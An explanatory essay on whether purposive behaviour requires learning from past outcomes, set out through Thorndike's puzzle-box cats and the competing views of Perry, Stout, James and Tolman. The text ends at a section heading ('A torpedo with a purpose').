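# Does purposive behaviour require learning from past outcomes?

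## The claim and the words it uses

Purposive behaviour is behaviour that occurs for the sake of an end, as when a cat scratches at a door to get out or a bird carries twigs to build a nest. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what a creature needs to behave this way. One answer, which American psychologists were debating by 1918, is that it must be able to learn from how its earlier acts turned out. On this view, a creature whose successes and failures don't affect its later behaviour may react to its surroundings, and may even end up somewhere that suits it, but it does nothing in order to get there. Others reply that an animal which keeps at something until it succeeds has a purpose, whether or not it does any better next time.

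People on both sides have argued over the same experiment with cats.

### A cat in a box

In the late 1890s Edward Thorndike, a psychologist at Columbia University, shut hungry cats in wooden boxes about 20 inches long and left food outside where they could see it. In most of the boxes, one simple act would open the door. *Animal Intelligence* (1898) describes box A, where a wire loop hung six inches above the floor at the front. A cat that clawed the loop, bit it or rubbed against it in the right way drew the bolt. According to the psychologist Eliot Hearst, these studies were the first deliberate and extended use of experiments to study animal learning.

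A cat put in a puzzle box for the first time doesn't know that pulling the loop opens the door. It tries to squeeze through any opening, bites the bars, pushes its paws through the gaps and claws at whatever it can reach. It takes little notice of the food outside. Thorndike wrote that it "seems simply to strive instinctively to escape from confinement", and that it would go on like this for eight or ten minutes without a break. Eventually a paw catches the loop by accident and the door opens.

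Cat 12, a kitten of about five months, was put in box A twenty-four times. Its first escape took 160 seconds, the next five took 30, 90, 60, 15 and 28, and the last three took 6, 6 and 7. The average fell from about 64 seconds over the first six escapes to 7 over the last six. The times fall unevenly because the early escapes happen by luck, so the second or third can easily take longer than an earlier one. With practice, the cat drops the useless movements and goes more or less straight to the loop.

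Thorndike (1911) later generalised this as the law of effect in *Animal Intelligence*. When an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation, other things being equal, and so are more likely to recur when it does. Discomfort weakens the connection, and the greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change. A satisfying state is one that an animal makes no effort to escape and often works to reach or keep. This definition does not refer to the cat's feelings. It also implies that the cat works to reach some states before it has learned anything about the box.

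Learning also depends on how soon the outcome follows the action. Thorndike imagined four boxes whose doors open one, five, fifty or five hundred seconds after a cat turns a button. He thought the cat would learn fastest with the one-second delay and would almost certainly never learn with the five-hundred-second delay.

Textbooks usually tell the story this simply, but Clark (2019), in *Comparative Psychology and the Objectification of Mind*, points out that a closer reading of the experiment reveals several controls that the simple version leaves out. It also reveals cats that did not fit that version. Five of the eight cats in box G, which had an ordinary thumb latch, never learned to escape. Two others, an old cat and an unusually sluggish one, hardly struggled at first. They began trying to get out whenever the experimenter put them in only after he had let them out and fed them a few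 times.

### The same cat with nothing kept

Suppose that after each escape, every trace of the kitten's time in the box is erased, while its hunger, strength and instincts stay the same. Over twenty-four more trials, its escape times will not fall. They will vary with how soon a paw happens to meet the loop. Nobody watching a single escape could tell this kitten from an ordinary one on its first day, because it squeezes and bites just as hard and goes out to the food when the door opens. Is it trying to get out?

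If Thorndike was right about the five-hundred-second box, a healthy cat in it would open the door again and again without ever getting quicker, so the case is less fanciful than it sounds.

Thorndike gave a reason to doubt that the kitten is trying, natural as that description is. He rejected the idea that being in a difficulty tends, in itself, to make an animal respond so as to end the difficulty. On his account, the difficulty acts only as a stimulus. Cats claw when something confines them because they are built that way, and relief then strengthens whichever connection happened to bring it. Without this strengthening, the opening of the door would not affect what this kitten does the next time.

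The same doubt applies to an ordinary kitten on its first day, which has not learned anything about the box either. If the wiped kitten is not trying to get out, it is hard to see why the ordinary one would be before its second visit. Anyone who treats the two differently has to point to something the ordinary kitten already has, such as the ability to learn from what is about to happen.

The two cats that did not struggle at first later tried to escape because they had been let out and fed, so a wipe would remove most of their effort, not just their improvement. How much an animal's behaviour depends on past results can therefore differ even between two cats in the same box.

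### Some terms

Many processes lead to a result without occurring for the sake of it. The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), gives the example of cooling water, which tends to form ice but does not cool for the sake of freezing. Perry thought that an event occurs for the sake of a result only if its tendency to produce that result helps explain why it occurs. The disputes are largely about what could make this true of a cat's behaviour.

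Striving, which older writers call conation, means being driven towards an end and staying unsatisfied until one reaches it. The British psychologists G. F. Stout and William McDougall held that creatures feel striving. The word describes the kitten's first ten minutes well enough even if we leave open what, if anything, the kitten feels.

A try is one act on the way to an end, such as one clawing at the door. An episode is the whole attempt, from the start until the animal succeeds or gives up. The definition includes giving up because a cat can stop without succeeding. In *Instinct and Purpose* (1920), the psychologist Edward Tolman mentions one so exhausted that it makes no more responses. Thorndike and Tolman both call an episode a "trial", which is confusing because the trials in "trial and error" are single tries.

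Memory within an episode is a trace of earlier tries that affects later tries in the same attempt, as when a cat leaves a bar alone because it has just failed to move it. Memory between episodes is a trace of one attempt that affects later attempts, for which cat 12's falling times are the standard evidence. The wipe removed only memory between episodes. A wipe after every try would also remove memory within an episode, so the cat could not tell which bars it had already tested.

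Neither kind of memory has to involve recollection. After being in box C 36 times, Cat 2 was consistently getting out in eight seconds. When it went back two weeks later, it got out in 3, 9 and 8 seconds. Thorndike saw no reason to think it remembered the earlier visits. He compared such a cat to a swimmer in early summer, who swims on hitting the water without first recalling how he swam the year before.

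Researchers on animal memory use a similar pair of terms, working memory and reference memory. Funahashi (2017), in *Working Memory in the Prefrontal Cortex*, explains that in animal studies working memory retains what an animal needs for one trial only, while reference memory retains what is useful over many trials, sometimes for months. *Learning spatial orientation tasks in the radial-maze*, a study of inbred mice, gives the example of a maze with several arms. Working memory covers which arms the animal has already visited, and the animal must clear this before the next trial to avoid mistakes. Reference memory covers the fact that there is food at the ends of the arms. The two terms match memory within and between episodes closely but not exactly, since one of the tasks Funahashi lists under working memory requires a monkey to alternate between two food wells, and so to remember its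 last choice in the next trial.

### Four claims about learning

"Purpose requires learning" can mean several things, and people slide between them.

1. Learning from results is necessary for purpose. A creature that cannot do it has no purposes.
2. Learning from results is sufficient for purpose. Any creature that does it has purposes.
3. Learning from results is evidence of purpose. It is how an observer finds out, and a creature might have purposes without it.
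4. The capacity to learn from results is what counts, whether or not the creature ever uses it.

This report examines the claim that purposive behaviour requires learning from past outcomes. The other three claims are relevant mostly because an argument for one of them can be mistaken for an argument that learning is necessary.

Someone could agree that learning is necessary for purpose and still deny that it is sufficient. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner went further, arguing that past reinforcement explains well-adapted behaviour without any recourse to purpose, as *Without Miracles* recounts. Thorndike's box Z also bears on sufficiency. The experimenter opened the way out whenever a cat licked itself, and the cats learned to lick soon after they went in. But the lick shrank over time to a quick turn of the head with a flick or two of the tongue. When this failed to get a cat out, the cat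 did not at once repeat it, as it would have done after pressing a latch without success. Thorndike said he did not know why. These cats had learned from results, yet their licking looks less like an effort to get out than the clawing of a kitten that has learned nothing. I would not rest much on one box, but it counts against treating learning and trying as the same thing.

The claim about evidence is the easiest to mistake for a claim about necessity. If the wiped kitten's times never fall, an observer loses one good reason to think it is trying to get out, but it may still be trying. Flat times also don't prove that an animal has learned nothing, since it can store something without showing it in its behaviour. Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026) call this the problem of "behavioral silence" in *Learning*, a review of how different sciences define the word.

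Lövdén and colleagues report reasonable agreement that learning is a process, which makes it distinct from both the capacity to learn and what the process leaves behind. If an experimenter lets each of the wiped kitten's traces form and then erases it, the kitten still has the capacity to learn and loses only the product. If its brain cannot form the traces at all, it lacks the capacity. The escape times would be the same in both cases. Someone who claims that purposive behaviour requires learning can therefore say instead that it requires the capacity to learn, and will probably have to, given the problem of the ordinary kitten's first day. But purpose would then depend on a fact about the kitten that makes no difference to anything it does in the box that day.

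### What counts as learning from results

Thorndike started from the principle that if the same situation produces two different responses in an animal, the animal must have changed in between. His examples of such changes include hunger, fatigue, sleep, learning, immunity, growth and old age. Several of these could alter escape times. A kitten slows down when it is tired or has an injured paw. A growing kitten might get faster just by getting stronger, and most of Thorndike's cats were well under a year old.

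Thorndike let four cats out of box Z for licking themselves and three for scratching themselves. The box and the confinement were the same, but the first group came to lick and the second to scratch. Growth, fatigue or familiarity with the box cannot explain the difference, because none of them depends on which act opened the door. Learning from results does depend on it. Perry calls this learning "docility", in the old sense of teachability, meaning that successful acts become more likely and unsuccessful ones less likely.

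Habituation is a harder case, because most researchers do count it as learning. It is a declining response to a repeated stimulus, as when an animal stops startling at a repeated noise. The definition that Rankin and colleagues gave in 2009, quoted in *Habituation to pain*, excludes declines caused by tired senses or muscles. One way to tell the difference is to present a strong new stimulus, which brings a habituated response back. *Learning in Plants*, a paper on the sensitive plant *Mimosa pudica*, lists this effect among the standard signs of habituation. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, review evidence that habituation can also be specific to the place where it happened. But the response declines because the stimulus is repeated, whether or not responding ever achieved anything. It can be hard to tell from outside whether a response faded for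 this reason. The kittens' howling faded with experience, which could be because howling had never opened a door or because the kittens had got used to boxes.

The claim that purpose requires learning is about learning from results, so it also leaves out other kinds of learning. Under Thorndike's second law, the law of exercise, frequent and vigorous repetition is enough to connect a response more firmly with a situation, so practice could entrench a useless movement. Lövdén and colleagues propose a still wider definition, under which a system learns when it processes information from its environment and this changes what it can do and how it reacts to that information. By this standard, a person who reads that Paris is the capital of France has learned something, though no act of theirs succeeded or failed. A creature could therefore learn a great deal without learning from results.

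### The four positions

Perry holds that a creature acts for the sake of an end only if the success or failure of its past acts can change what it does next. Tolman holds that persistence is enough, so a cat that hits about until it gets out is acting in order to get out, even if it never gets faster. Others, including the philosopher Ruth Millikan, look to the behaviour's history. *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* describes her theory as one on which a behaviour can owe its function to past natural selection or past reward. On the last view, which draws on Stout and McDougall, the creature must also foresee the end or feel the striving.

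## The case that purpose requires learning from results

Thorndike's cats got faster at escaping because some effect of each escape lasted until the next. Stout and Perry both argued that acting for the sake of an end depends on such a lasting effect, but they differed over how long it has to last. Stout mostly had in mind a single attempt, in which what an animal has just done affects what it does next. Perry required the outcome of one attempt to change what the animal does in later ones.

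### What has to last for there to be progress

Stout's 1899 textbook, *A Manual of Psychology*, held that a process can advance towards an end only if the results of its earlier stages persist, because the later stages have to build on them. If those results did not persist, a mind could keep changing indefinitely without getting any further.

He borrowed an example from the psychologist James Ward. Someone comes across a strange flower and looks at it half a dozen times over a few minutes. At first they notice only the general outline, then the arrangement of the petals and stamens, and later how the anthers are attached and what shape the ovary has. Each look adds something because the earlier ones have left something behind, without which the sixth look would yield only the outline again.

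In the flower example, what the person saw earlier is still part of what they see now. Stout thought that past experience can also affect present experience without reappearing in it. The last note of a tune may be the only one the listener is aware of when it sounds, yet they hear it as the end of that tune, and a wrong note there would spoil the whole. Similarly, "mystify" and "simplify" end with the same sound, but a speaker who reaches it still knows which word they are saying, even though the opening syllables have gone.

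Rhythm is a clearer example because the sounds can be identical. In experiments that Stout described, people heard a series of as many as fifteen or sixteen sounds, 0.2 to 0.3 seconds apart, and could tell without counting whether another series was the same length. Since the last sound in a series is physically the same as the first, any difference in how it strikes the listener must come from a lasting effect of the earlier sounds.

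He called this cumulative effect of earlier phases on later ones "primary retentiveness". The word "primary" distinguishes it from recalling and associating ideas, which he treated as further processes. It is an undemanding kind of memory within an episode, since a listener doesn't have to recollect the first bar of a tune to hear the last.

This argument is convincing for looking and listening, but it is harder to extend to every kind of end, because the results of earlier stages can persist outside the creature. Stout mentions a man climbing a cliff whose whole attention goes to gaining and keeping his holds. If he forgot each hold as he left it, he would still have gained the height, and a bird that forgot each twig would still have a partly built nest. The principle is also hard to apply to the cat in the puzzle box. A paw that catches the wire loop opens the door just as well on the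 first swipe as on the hundredth, so the cat can reach its end without having made any progress towards it until the last second. The principle applies most clearly where an end takes several stages and the creature itself has to carry the results from one stage to the next.

### From varied effort to learning

In a later chapter of the *Manual*, on perception, Stout gave the example of a kitten that has never hunted. It will lie in wait for a ball of thread, creep up on it, gather itself, pounce, and attack it with teeth and claws. If these were separate reflexes, each stimulus would set off its own reaction and nothing would connect them. Stout thought they were phases of one activity, and that each new sight or touch only gave it an occasion to continue. In his view, the animal feels this activity as a striving, and the activity stops when it reaches its goal.

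Animals also show what Stout called "persistency with varied effort". One of his examples came from a Mr Batchelder, who had raised two young squirrels on cream and water, then on bread, milk and biscuits. When he gave them hickory nuts, which were new to them, the bolder squirrel gnawed at one for more than half an hour before it reached the kernel. Within a few days both could open the nuts quickly and had lost interest in biscuits. Stout concluded from such behaviour that a process which could carry on unchanged while it was failing would not be a process towards an end.

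That condition applies within a single attempt. The squirrel has to change what it is doing when its gnawing gets nowhere, but it need not have opened a nut before. Stout accepted this. He described varied effort as an adaptation to present rather than past experience, and as a precondition of learning from earlier results, not merely a consequence of it. An animal that stopped after trying one thing would have no other attempts to learn from. On his account, learning grows out of trying, which is nearly the reverse of the claim that purpose requires learning.

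Stout still thought that both had the same source. During a first attempt, traces of what the animal has already done help to shape what it does next. These traces merge into what he called a cumulative disposition, which outlasts the attempt. When the situation recurs, it reactivates the whole disposition, which the earlier experience has altered, so the activity takes a different course from the start. Stout called this "acquirement of meaning" and thought that intelligent learning was impossible without it.

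Lloyd Morgan, a British student of animal behaviour, observed a two-day-old chick that had learned to pick out bits of egg yolk from bits of egg white. He gave it pieces of orange peel about the same size as the yolk. The chick seized one, dropped it and shook its head, then seized another, dropped that too and scratched at the base of its beak. After this it would not touch the peel, and when Morgan put yolk down again, it refused that as well. Later it looked at the yolk hesitantly, touched a piece without taking hold of it, then pecked again and swallowed. Two bad mouthfuls could have made the chick careful with things that looked like the peel without its having to picture the taste.

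Learning of this kind is slow. Wesley Mills, who kept diaries of young animals from birth, recorded a kitten that wanted to get into some low bookshelves. On its twenty-eighth day, somebody barred the entrance. The kitten tried every part of the barricade, climbed on a nearby box, leapt at the curtain and gave up. A few days later it got in after many attempts. On the thirty-second day it failed, gave up, groomed itself, then tried harder and succeeded. By the thirty-fifth it had found a new and much higher way in. Stout stressed that one success did not guarantee the next and that the groping diminished only gradually. He quoted Thorndike's experiments at length for the same reason, and was struck by how well they agreed with conclusions he had already reached on more general grounds.

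He also used a patient called Voit to argue that a person can search for something without being able to picture it. Voit could not say what colour leaves were, or pick out the matching tablet from a coloured set. But he would go to the window, look for a tree and say "green" as soon as he saw it. Asked the colour of blood, he looked helplessly about the room and finally squeezed a spot on his hand until it bled. Asked about snow in summer, he did not bother to look. Voit must have kept something from his past to know where to look, but not images he could call up.

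Stout did not explain why the traces that guide one attempt must survive it. The chick would still have varied its pecks while its caution lasted, even if the caution had faded overnight. Similarly, the kitten whose memory an experimenter wipes after every escape has traces to guide it during each attempt. Stout compared an animal's separate activities to games of chess, each of which starts afresh, although the player's skill improves with practice. His comparison even suggests that such a kitten has purposes, since a player who never improved would still be playing each game to win.

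Stout also did not think that an animal has to learn its adaptations. Ants taken from the nest immediately after hatching, and set apart to found a new one, still adapted to changing conditions. When a nest becomes too damp, ants pierce it with holes until it looks like a sponge. In cold, rainy weather they carry the more mature larvae down to lower chambers. Stout took these adjustments to be inborn, though he admitted that they were less free than those of a boxer or a fencer, because they respond to fairly fixed circumstances. Perry would have classed the ants with the thermostat, as not purposive.

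### Why a tendency is not a purpose

In an earlier paper, Perry had provisionally defined a purposive action as one that occurs because it agrees with what the agent expects. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, he asked whether purpose could be explained without expectation, by the way some processes point towards the future.

The speed of a body falling from rest is *v = gt*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is time. This law covers the future as well as the past, and one can use it to work out an earlier speed from a later one. Physical laws like this might suggest that purpose and mechanism are the same relation, read in opposite directions.

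Perry replied that *t* stands for the time since the body began to fall. After two seconds it is moving at about 19.6 metres per second, whether it then hits the ground or falls for another minute. Although events don't run backwards, people can infer the earlier speed from the later one, but only because the time already elapsed has fixed the later one.

People also say that a process "tends" towards a state, usually because the state stands out. A body that is slowing down tends towards rest. Rest is not the purpose of the process, although it is natural to see it that way because rest is a new condition and not just a very small amount of motion. The same law produces the stop and the slow crawl just before it, and the body does not slow down for the sake of the crawl. Perry thought the same about the tendency of energy to dissipate. The second law of thermodynamics would describe a purpose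 only if each change of energy occurred at least partly because it was a step towards general dissipation.

A striking outcome is no better as evidence of purpose when two processes combine to produce it. Perry quoted the philosopher G. H. Palmer on the storm that arose soon after the Spanish Armada sailed. One could trace all the causes of the storm and all the causes of the sailing without finding the wreck in either. The wreck mattered a great deal to England, but among a large number of coincidences some are bound to be remarkable. Perry allowed that a coincidence might have a purposive explanation, but he wanted some further fact about how it came about.

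He responded similarly to the idea that one thing can act "for" another by helping it along. The shape of the land favours a river's flow to the sea only in that it is one of the causes of that flow. Anyone who reads more into "favours" is attributing to the land an interest in the outcome. For Perry, purpose required the outcome to help explain why the earlier events occurred, and it does not do so in any of these cases.

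### From the thermostat to the migrating bird

Living things reach certain states by adjusting what they do, rather than simply ending up in them. A person coughs when something lodges in the larynx and breathes faster when the muscles give off too much carbon dioxide. Perry called this "complementary adjustment", in which the organism's response varies with its surroundings and the two together keep producing the same overall result.

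In its simplest form, which he called compensatory adjustment, the response cancels a disturbance and restores the organism's previous state. This differs from merely settling into a state, as an ordinary clock does when it runs down and stops. A clock that wound itself whenever its spring ran down would be maintaining something, and in that respect it would resemble an organism. A candle flame regains its shape after a gust of wind, but this is not compensatory adjustment, because the flame does nothing to oppose the gust. Its shape returns when the wind drops because the causes that produced it are still operating.

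A thermostat does qualify. When the temperature in the house falls below the dial setting, the thermostat turns on the furnace, which runs until it has replaced the lost heat. Perry did not think it mattered that people design and build thermostats. He saw no reason such a mechanism could not have arisen in nature, and how it came to exist is a separate question from how it works.

Growth needs a slightly different description, because a growing organism moves towards a condition it has never been in. Perry called this progressive adjustment and illustrated it with invented numbers. If the environment contributes 1, 3, 5 and then 2, the organism contributes 1, 0, −1 and 3, so the totals are 2, 3, 4 and 5. The totals continue to rise until they reach 10, when growth is complete and the organism begins to maintain what it has. Only the totals follow an order, because the organism makes up any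 shortfall from the environment and offsets any excess. A hungry animal's search for food works in the same way, since each response has to combine with what the animal happens to find.

Preparatory adjustment, in which the response begins before there is anything to correct, looks most like purpose. Perry's main example, taken from the physiologist R. S. Lillie, is a bird that sets off for the south in autumn, when the air has cooled only a little. The whole journey offsets the change of season, although no single day's flight offsets that day's slight chill. By midwinter the bird is somewhere warm and has avoided the cold that would have harmed it. Similarly, when an animal runs from a distant enemy, the whole run counters the pursuit, although the first few steps do not cancel anything.

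Perry thought that the bird flies south because of the autumn, not because of the coming winter. Lillie had observed that only a small, often inconspicuous part of the whole situation sets off such behaviour. The bird responds to cool air in a fixed way, and because the seasons are regular, cool autumn air comes before winter.

### The result as independent variable

Perry summed up all these adjustments in one formula, *E + R = C*. *E* is what the environment does, *R* is the organism's response and *C* is the constant outcome. In growth and migration, *C* is an orderly series or the sum of a whole cycle, but the relation is the same.

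Suppose a thermostat keeps a room at 68 degrees. If the weather alone would leave the room at 60, the furnace has to add 8 degrees, and if the weather would leave it at 64, the furnace has to add 4. The formula is *R = C − E*, where *R* is the heating in degrees, *C* is the temperature the thermostat maintains, and *E* is the temperature the weather alone would produce. The furnace does more on the first day because the weather is colder. The final temperature cannot explain the difference, since it is the same on both days.

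The position of the thermostat's dial is a present fact about the machine, and the result can differ from it. One might object that the outcome is not fixed, because the owner can turn the dial up to 72 and make the furnace do more. But if somebody blocks the duct between the furnace and the room, the thermostat will still turn the furnace on at 60 degrees, although no warmth reaches the room. Similarly, if the south happened to be colder than the north one winter, the same autumn chill would still send the bird south.

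Perry argued that a response occurs because of its result only if the result is the independent variable, the one whose changes bring about changes in the others. The organism must respond in a certain way when doing so leads to a given result, and not otherwise. A thermostat and a migrating bird fail this test. Perry called their behaviour automatic, meaning that anyone who knows the stimulus can deduce the response from a constant rule. Their behaviour follows a law that describes a useful outcome, but it does not occur because the outcome is useful. He allowed that natural selection might explain why birds with such a rule exist.

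### How learning meets the demand

Perry ended the 1917 paper by reserving the language of purpose for "plastic or modifiable adjustment", and pointed ahead to *Docility and Purposiveness*, which came out in January 1918. According to Tolman's summary of the later paper in *Instinct and Purpose*, Perry called a cat's behaviour in the puzzle box purposive mainly because the cat selects the successful act by learning it and rejects the others.

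This meets the requirement in the 1917 paper, because which act the cat keeps depends on which act had the result. In box A, the cat keeps clawing the loop and drops its other movements. If biting the bars had opened the door, it would have kept biting them instead.

Thorndike's box Z comes close to a direct test, because the cats that licked and the cats that scratched differed only in which act had led to release. The result was therefore the independent variable. If an experimenter changed what a furnace achieves, its thermostat would still respond to the temperature by the same rule.

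Learning is only part of the account, because it selects the means but does not by itself provide the end. Tolman mentions that Perry distinguished a "higher propensity" from "lower propensities", and compares these with his own distinction between the internal state that keeps an animal at a task and the particular acts that this state makes ready. In the puzzle box, the internal state would be the hunger or the urge to get out, and the acts would be clawing, biting and squeezing. Something like the urge has to be there from the beginning, because it determines what counts as a success. A cat with no interest in leaving would have no reason to keep whichever act had opened the door.

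Perry returned to the subject in *A Behavioristic View of Purpose* (1921). Behaviourism was then a new programme of studying the mind through what organisms do. In the passages that *The once and future behaviorism* (2014) reprints, Perry denies that this means leaving consciousness out. In his view, an enlightened behaviourist keeps all the facts that introspection provides and gives up only the theory that introspection reveals the basic units of mental life. Perry thought an animal's habit was a simpler mental phenomenon than a sensation a person identifies by introspection, and so a better place to start.

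Docility suits this programme because an observer can test for it by changing what an act leads to and watching what the animal does. Being testable in this way would make docility only evidence of purpose. But Perry's main argument concerns what must be true for an act to occur because of its result, and that requirement holds whether or not anyone is watching.

### What "because of its result" can mean

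An act comes before its result, so this morning's opening of the door cannot have caused the swipe that opened it. Perry almost certainly agreed, given what he said about the falling body. The phrase therefore has to refer to kinds of acts and kinds of results. A cat claws the loop on its twentieth visit because clawing opened the door on earlier visits and left a trace in the cat. The opening that is about to happen is an event of the same kind, but it does not cause the clawing.

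Perry's condition was that the response occurs when it leads to the result and not otherwise, but this makes the link between an act and its result looser than that wording suggests. If somebody disconnects the loop overnight, the cat will very probably still go straight to it in the morning and claw, because clawing used to open the door, and the door will stay shut. An animal that learns can therefore meet Perry's condition over a run of visits and still fail to meet it on any one of them.

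A thermostat also responds to past results in a sense. The furnace warms the room, the thermostat registers the change, and the furnace goes off. But suppose two houses are at 60 degrees with both dials at 68. In one, the furnace heated the rooms well all day until somebody opened a window. In the other, it has been running since dawn with hardly any effect. Both thermostats will call for heat in the same way, because the furnace's earlier results affect them only through the current temperature. By contrast, two cats in box Z can be equally hungry and in the same surroundings, yet one licks itself while the other scratches, because different acts let them out before.

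A thermostat's response *R* depends only on the present situation *E*, so *R = f(E)*. An animal's response on its *n*th attempt also depends on what its earlier acts led to, so *Rₙ = f(Eₙ, M₁, …, Mₙ₋₁)*, where each *M* is an earlier act together with its outcome. Both responses follow rules, and someone who knew exactly how a cat learns and everything that had happened to it might predict its next move perfectly. Perry's distinction would still hold, because it depends on whether past results appear in the rule, not on whether the cat is unpredictable.

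The ordinary kitten's first visit is more of a problem, because the kitten has no earlier outcomes to draw on. Perry could call the visit purposive on the ground that the kitten's clawing is "modifiable" even before anything has modified it, but then the result would no longer explain the act. He needs a further argument to hold both that the first visit is purposive and that the result must explain the act.

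Perry could borrow from Stout. If the kitten gives up on a bar because it has just failed to move it, then past results, though only seconds old, are already affecting its behaviour within the first visit. This would cover most of the kitten's ten minutes in the box, though not its first try. It would also cover the kitten that forgets everything between visits, provided it forgets only after each escape. Perry would then have to give up the idea, which Tolman presents as Perry's view, that learning must show in later attempts.

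A larger gap in the argument is that Perry did not show that learning is necessary. He showed that an act's result does not help explain a fixed response but does help explain a learned one. Something other than learning might also make the result part of the explanation. His own provisional definition relied on expectation, and a creature that could expect a result might act because of it without having produced it before. Tolman describes a man trapped in a burning hotel who stops and thinks that a certain door leads to a corridor, and the corridor perhaps to some stairs. He may never have left by that route. He uses memory and association to imagine what lies behind the door, so he has learned things, but not from how this act turned out. To keep the claim, one would have to widen "past outcomes" to include whatever taught him about doors and corridors.

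### How far this is a choice of words

Perry conceded that he reserved the terms of purpose for adjustment that can be modified as a matter of convenience, which limits what the whole case can establish. He wrote that it would not be nonsense to call the temperature on the dial good, since the heating system tends to maintain it, to call a cold wind or an open window bad, or to call a plant's mature form good because its growth tends towards that form. He saw no "absolute ground" for refusing to use the terms of purpose here. He thought it was more important to distinguish the principles than to settle what to call them.

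Part of Perry's case still holds, because a cat changes its rule when its efforts fail and a thermostat does not, whatever we call them. But if the rest of his case is a matter of convenience, someone who says that a thermostat has a purpose is not mistaken. They have drawn the boundary in a different place, and Perry can only try to persuade them that his is more useful.

Perry had a stronger argument, which he used elsewhere in the same paper. He held that "in order to" and "for the sake of" imply that an event takes place because it has one sequel rather than another. According to Tolman, Perry regarded these as the "most unmistakably and unqualifiedly teleological expressions in common use". If he was right about what they imply, it is false, not just inconvenient, to say that a furnace comes on in order to keep the house at 68 degrees. The two positions are compatible if words such as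 "good" and "purpose" are loose enough to cover thermostats but "for the sake of" is not. In that case the thesis is more than a choice of label, but it depends on Perry's analysis of a phrase that other people may use differently.

Perry's definition also implies that a young bird on its first migration is not flying south to escape the winter, and that Batchelder's squirrel was not gnawing to get at the kernel until it had already reached one. Many people would sooner give up the definition than say this about the squirrel, which kept at a single nut for half an hour. But the definition clearly separates a cat from a thermostat, and it provides a way to test whether an animal's behaviour is purposive. Tolman, who took most of his own account from Perry's, thought the drawbacks outweighed these advantages.

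## The view that persistence towards an end is enough

The American psychologist William James had a test for purpose that Batchelder's squirrel could pass with its first nut. *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior* recounts how he explained it in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) by comparing iron filings with Romeo. The filings fly towards a magnet, but if somebody covers the magnet with a card, they stick to the card and stay there. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet while nothing is in his way, but if somebody builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way round. Romeo can keep changing his path to reach a fixed end, whereas the filings follow a fixed path that may or may not end at the magnet.

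James drew the same contrast between air bubbles and a frog, each trapped in water under an upturned jar. The bubbles lodge against the glass. The frog explores until it swims down and out under the rim, so it has to move away from the air to reach it. The frog would pass the test even if it had never been under a jar before and forgot the experience afterwards.

An animal does not need much of a brain to vary its means. The German physiologist Goltz found that frogs without cerebral hemispheres would often get out from under a glass bell by varying their means. In another experiment, a headless frog wiped acid off its right knee with its right foot, and after the experimenter amputated that foot, it would often use the left one. A single change of means is weak evidence of a fixed end, however, because a frog with two reflexes, one of which took over when the other failed, would also switch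 feet. Some writers at the time nevertheless concluded that the frog had been acting for a purpose all along.

### Tolman's two levels

Tolman explained persistence without referring to how it feels. In 1920 he compared a person to a slot machine, with stimuli as the pennies and responses as the sweets. A simple machine always gives the same sweet for the same penny, and he thought people differed from it in two ways. Their responses depend on their internal state, so a man who has just been slapped may refuse food. Their responses also change through learning. Tolman based his account of purpose on the internal state and left out learning.

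Tolman called such a state a "determining adjustment". While it lasts, it readies a particular group of acts, which he called "subordinate acts". He inferred that these states exist from behaviour such as a baby's first attempts to walk. The baby's leg movements are irregular, but while it is in the mood for walking, they are all walking movements. He thought that when individual acts vary but the kind of act persists, something underneath must be keeping the kind constant.

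On his account, the kitten in the puzzle box goes through these steps:

1. Hunger arouses a food-getting adjustment, which makes squeezing, biting and clawing ready.
2. Some feature of the box sets off one of these acts.
3. The movement brings the kitten up against another feature, which sets off another act.
4. Eventually a paw catches the loop, the door opens and the kitten eats.
5. Eating removes the hunger, so the adjustment ends and the acts stop.

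The adjustment provides the purpose, and the acts are the means. The kitten moves on from a bar because it has bumped into something else, so it does not have to remember that the bar failed to move. On Tolman's account, purposive behaviour requires no memory within an episode, let alone between episodes.

The acts can also be very inefficient. Tolman quoted a description of a Brazilian bird building a nest in a zoo in 1915. It bit at the air, picked up twigs and dropped them, and threw a stick out of the basket it was building in. Once it pulled at a tangled twig and dragged out a large part of the nest, but it still ended up with a neat nest.

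Tolman replied to Perry that the cat's behaviour would be purposive even if it never got any faster, because each time it "hits about until it gets out". He thought this was enough to justify saying that the cat hits about in order to get out, and pointed out that Perry himself had called such expressions unmistakably teleological. On this view, the kitten whose memory an experimenter wipes after every escape is trying to get out. Tolman acknowledged in a footnote that he had taken most of the idea from Perry, and said he differed mainly "in not going quite so far".

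Learning may even make purpose harder to see. A practised cat goes straight to the loop, so its acts no longer vary. Tolman thought the underlying adjustment tends to atrophy once habit has replaced this variation. The habit can still serve a higher adjustment, as a man's automatic stride serves the anger that is taking him to confront a business rival. Perry, by contrast, considered the practised cat the clearest case of purpose.

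Tolman also distinguished reaching an end from stopping. A kitten may bruise itself so badly that fear replaces the food-getting adjustment, and when the door opens the kitten hides instead of eating. Behaviour reaches its end only if one of the acts that the adjustment released removes the stimulus that aroused the adjustment.

This condition is too easily met. Suppose the kitten bites the bars and swallows enough paint to lose its appetite. Its own act has removed its hunger, so by Tolman's definition it has achieved its purpose, even though it is still in the box and has had no food. Requiring learning as well would not obviously solve the problem, since the kitten might learn to bite the bars whenever it was hungry.

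### Tolman brings docility back

In "Behaviorism and Purpose" (1925), Tolman still treated purpose as something an observer can find in behaviour. By 1932 he had added learning to the definition. According to a review of his book *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men*, he defined purpose by "persistence and docility", where docility means the capacity to learn. The reviewer remarked that experiments could show both even in *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism.

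If purposive behaviour requires both persistence and learning, the cat that never gets faster does not qualify, although Tolman had called it purposive in 1920. In this respect, his later definition is closer to Perry's than to his own earlier one.

An experiment by his student D. A. Macfarlane helps to explain why learning interested him. *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior* describes how Macfarlane trained rats to swim through a maze to reach food, then put in a raised floor so that they had to wade. After a single run to adjust, the rats did as well as before. Wading and swimming use very different movements, so the rats must have learned more than a sequence of strokes. They had learned something about where the food was and how to get there, and they could use it with whatever movements the maze allowed. This is good evidence that what an animal learns can be organised around an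 end. However, Macfarlane's rats had all learned the maze, so the experiment cannot show whether an animal that learned nothing would have an end.

### A torpedo with a purpose

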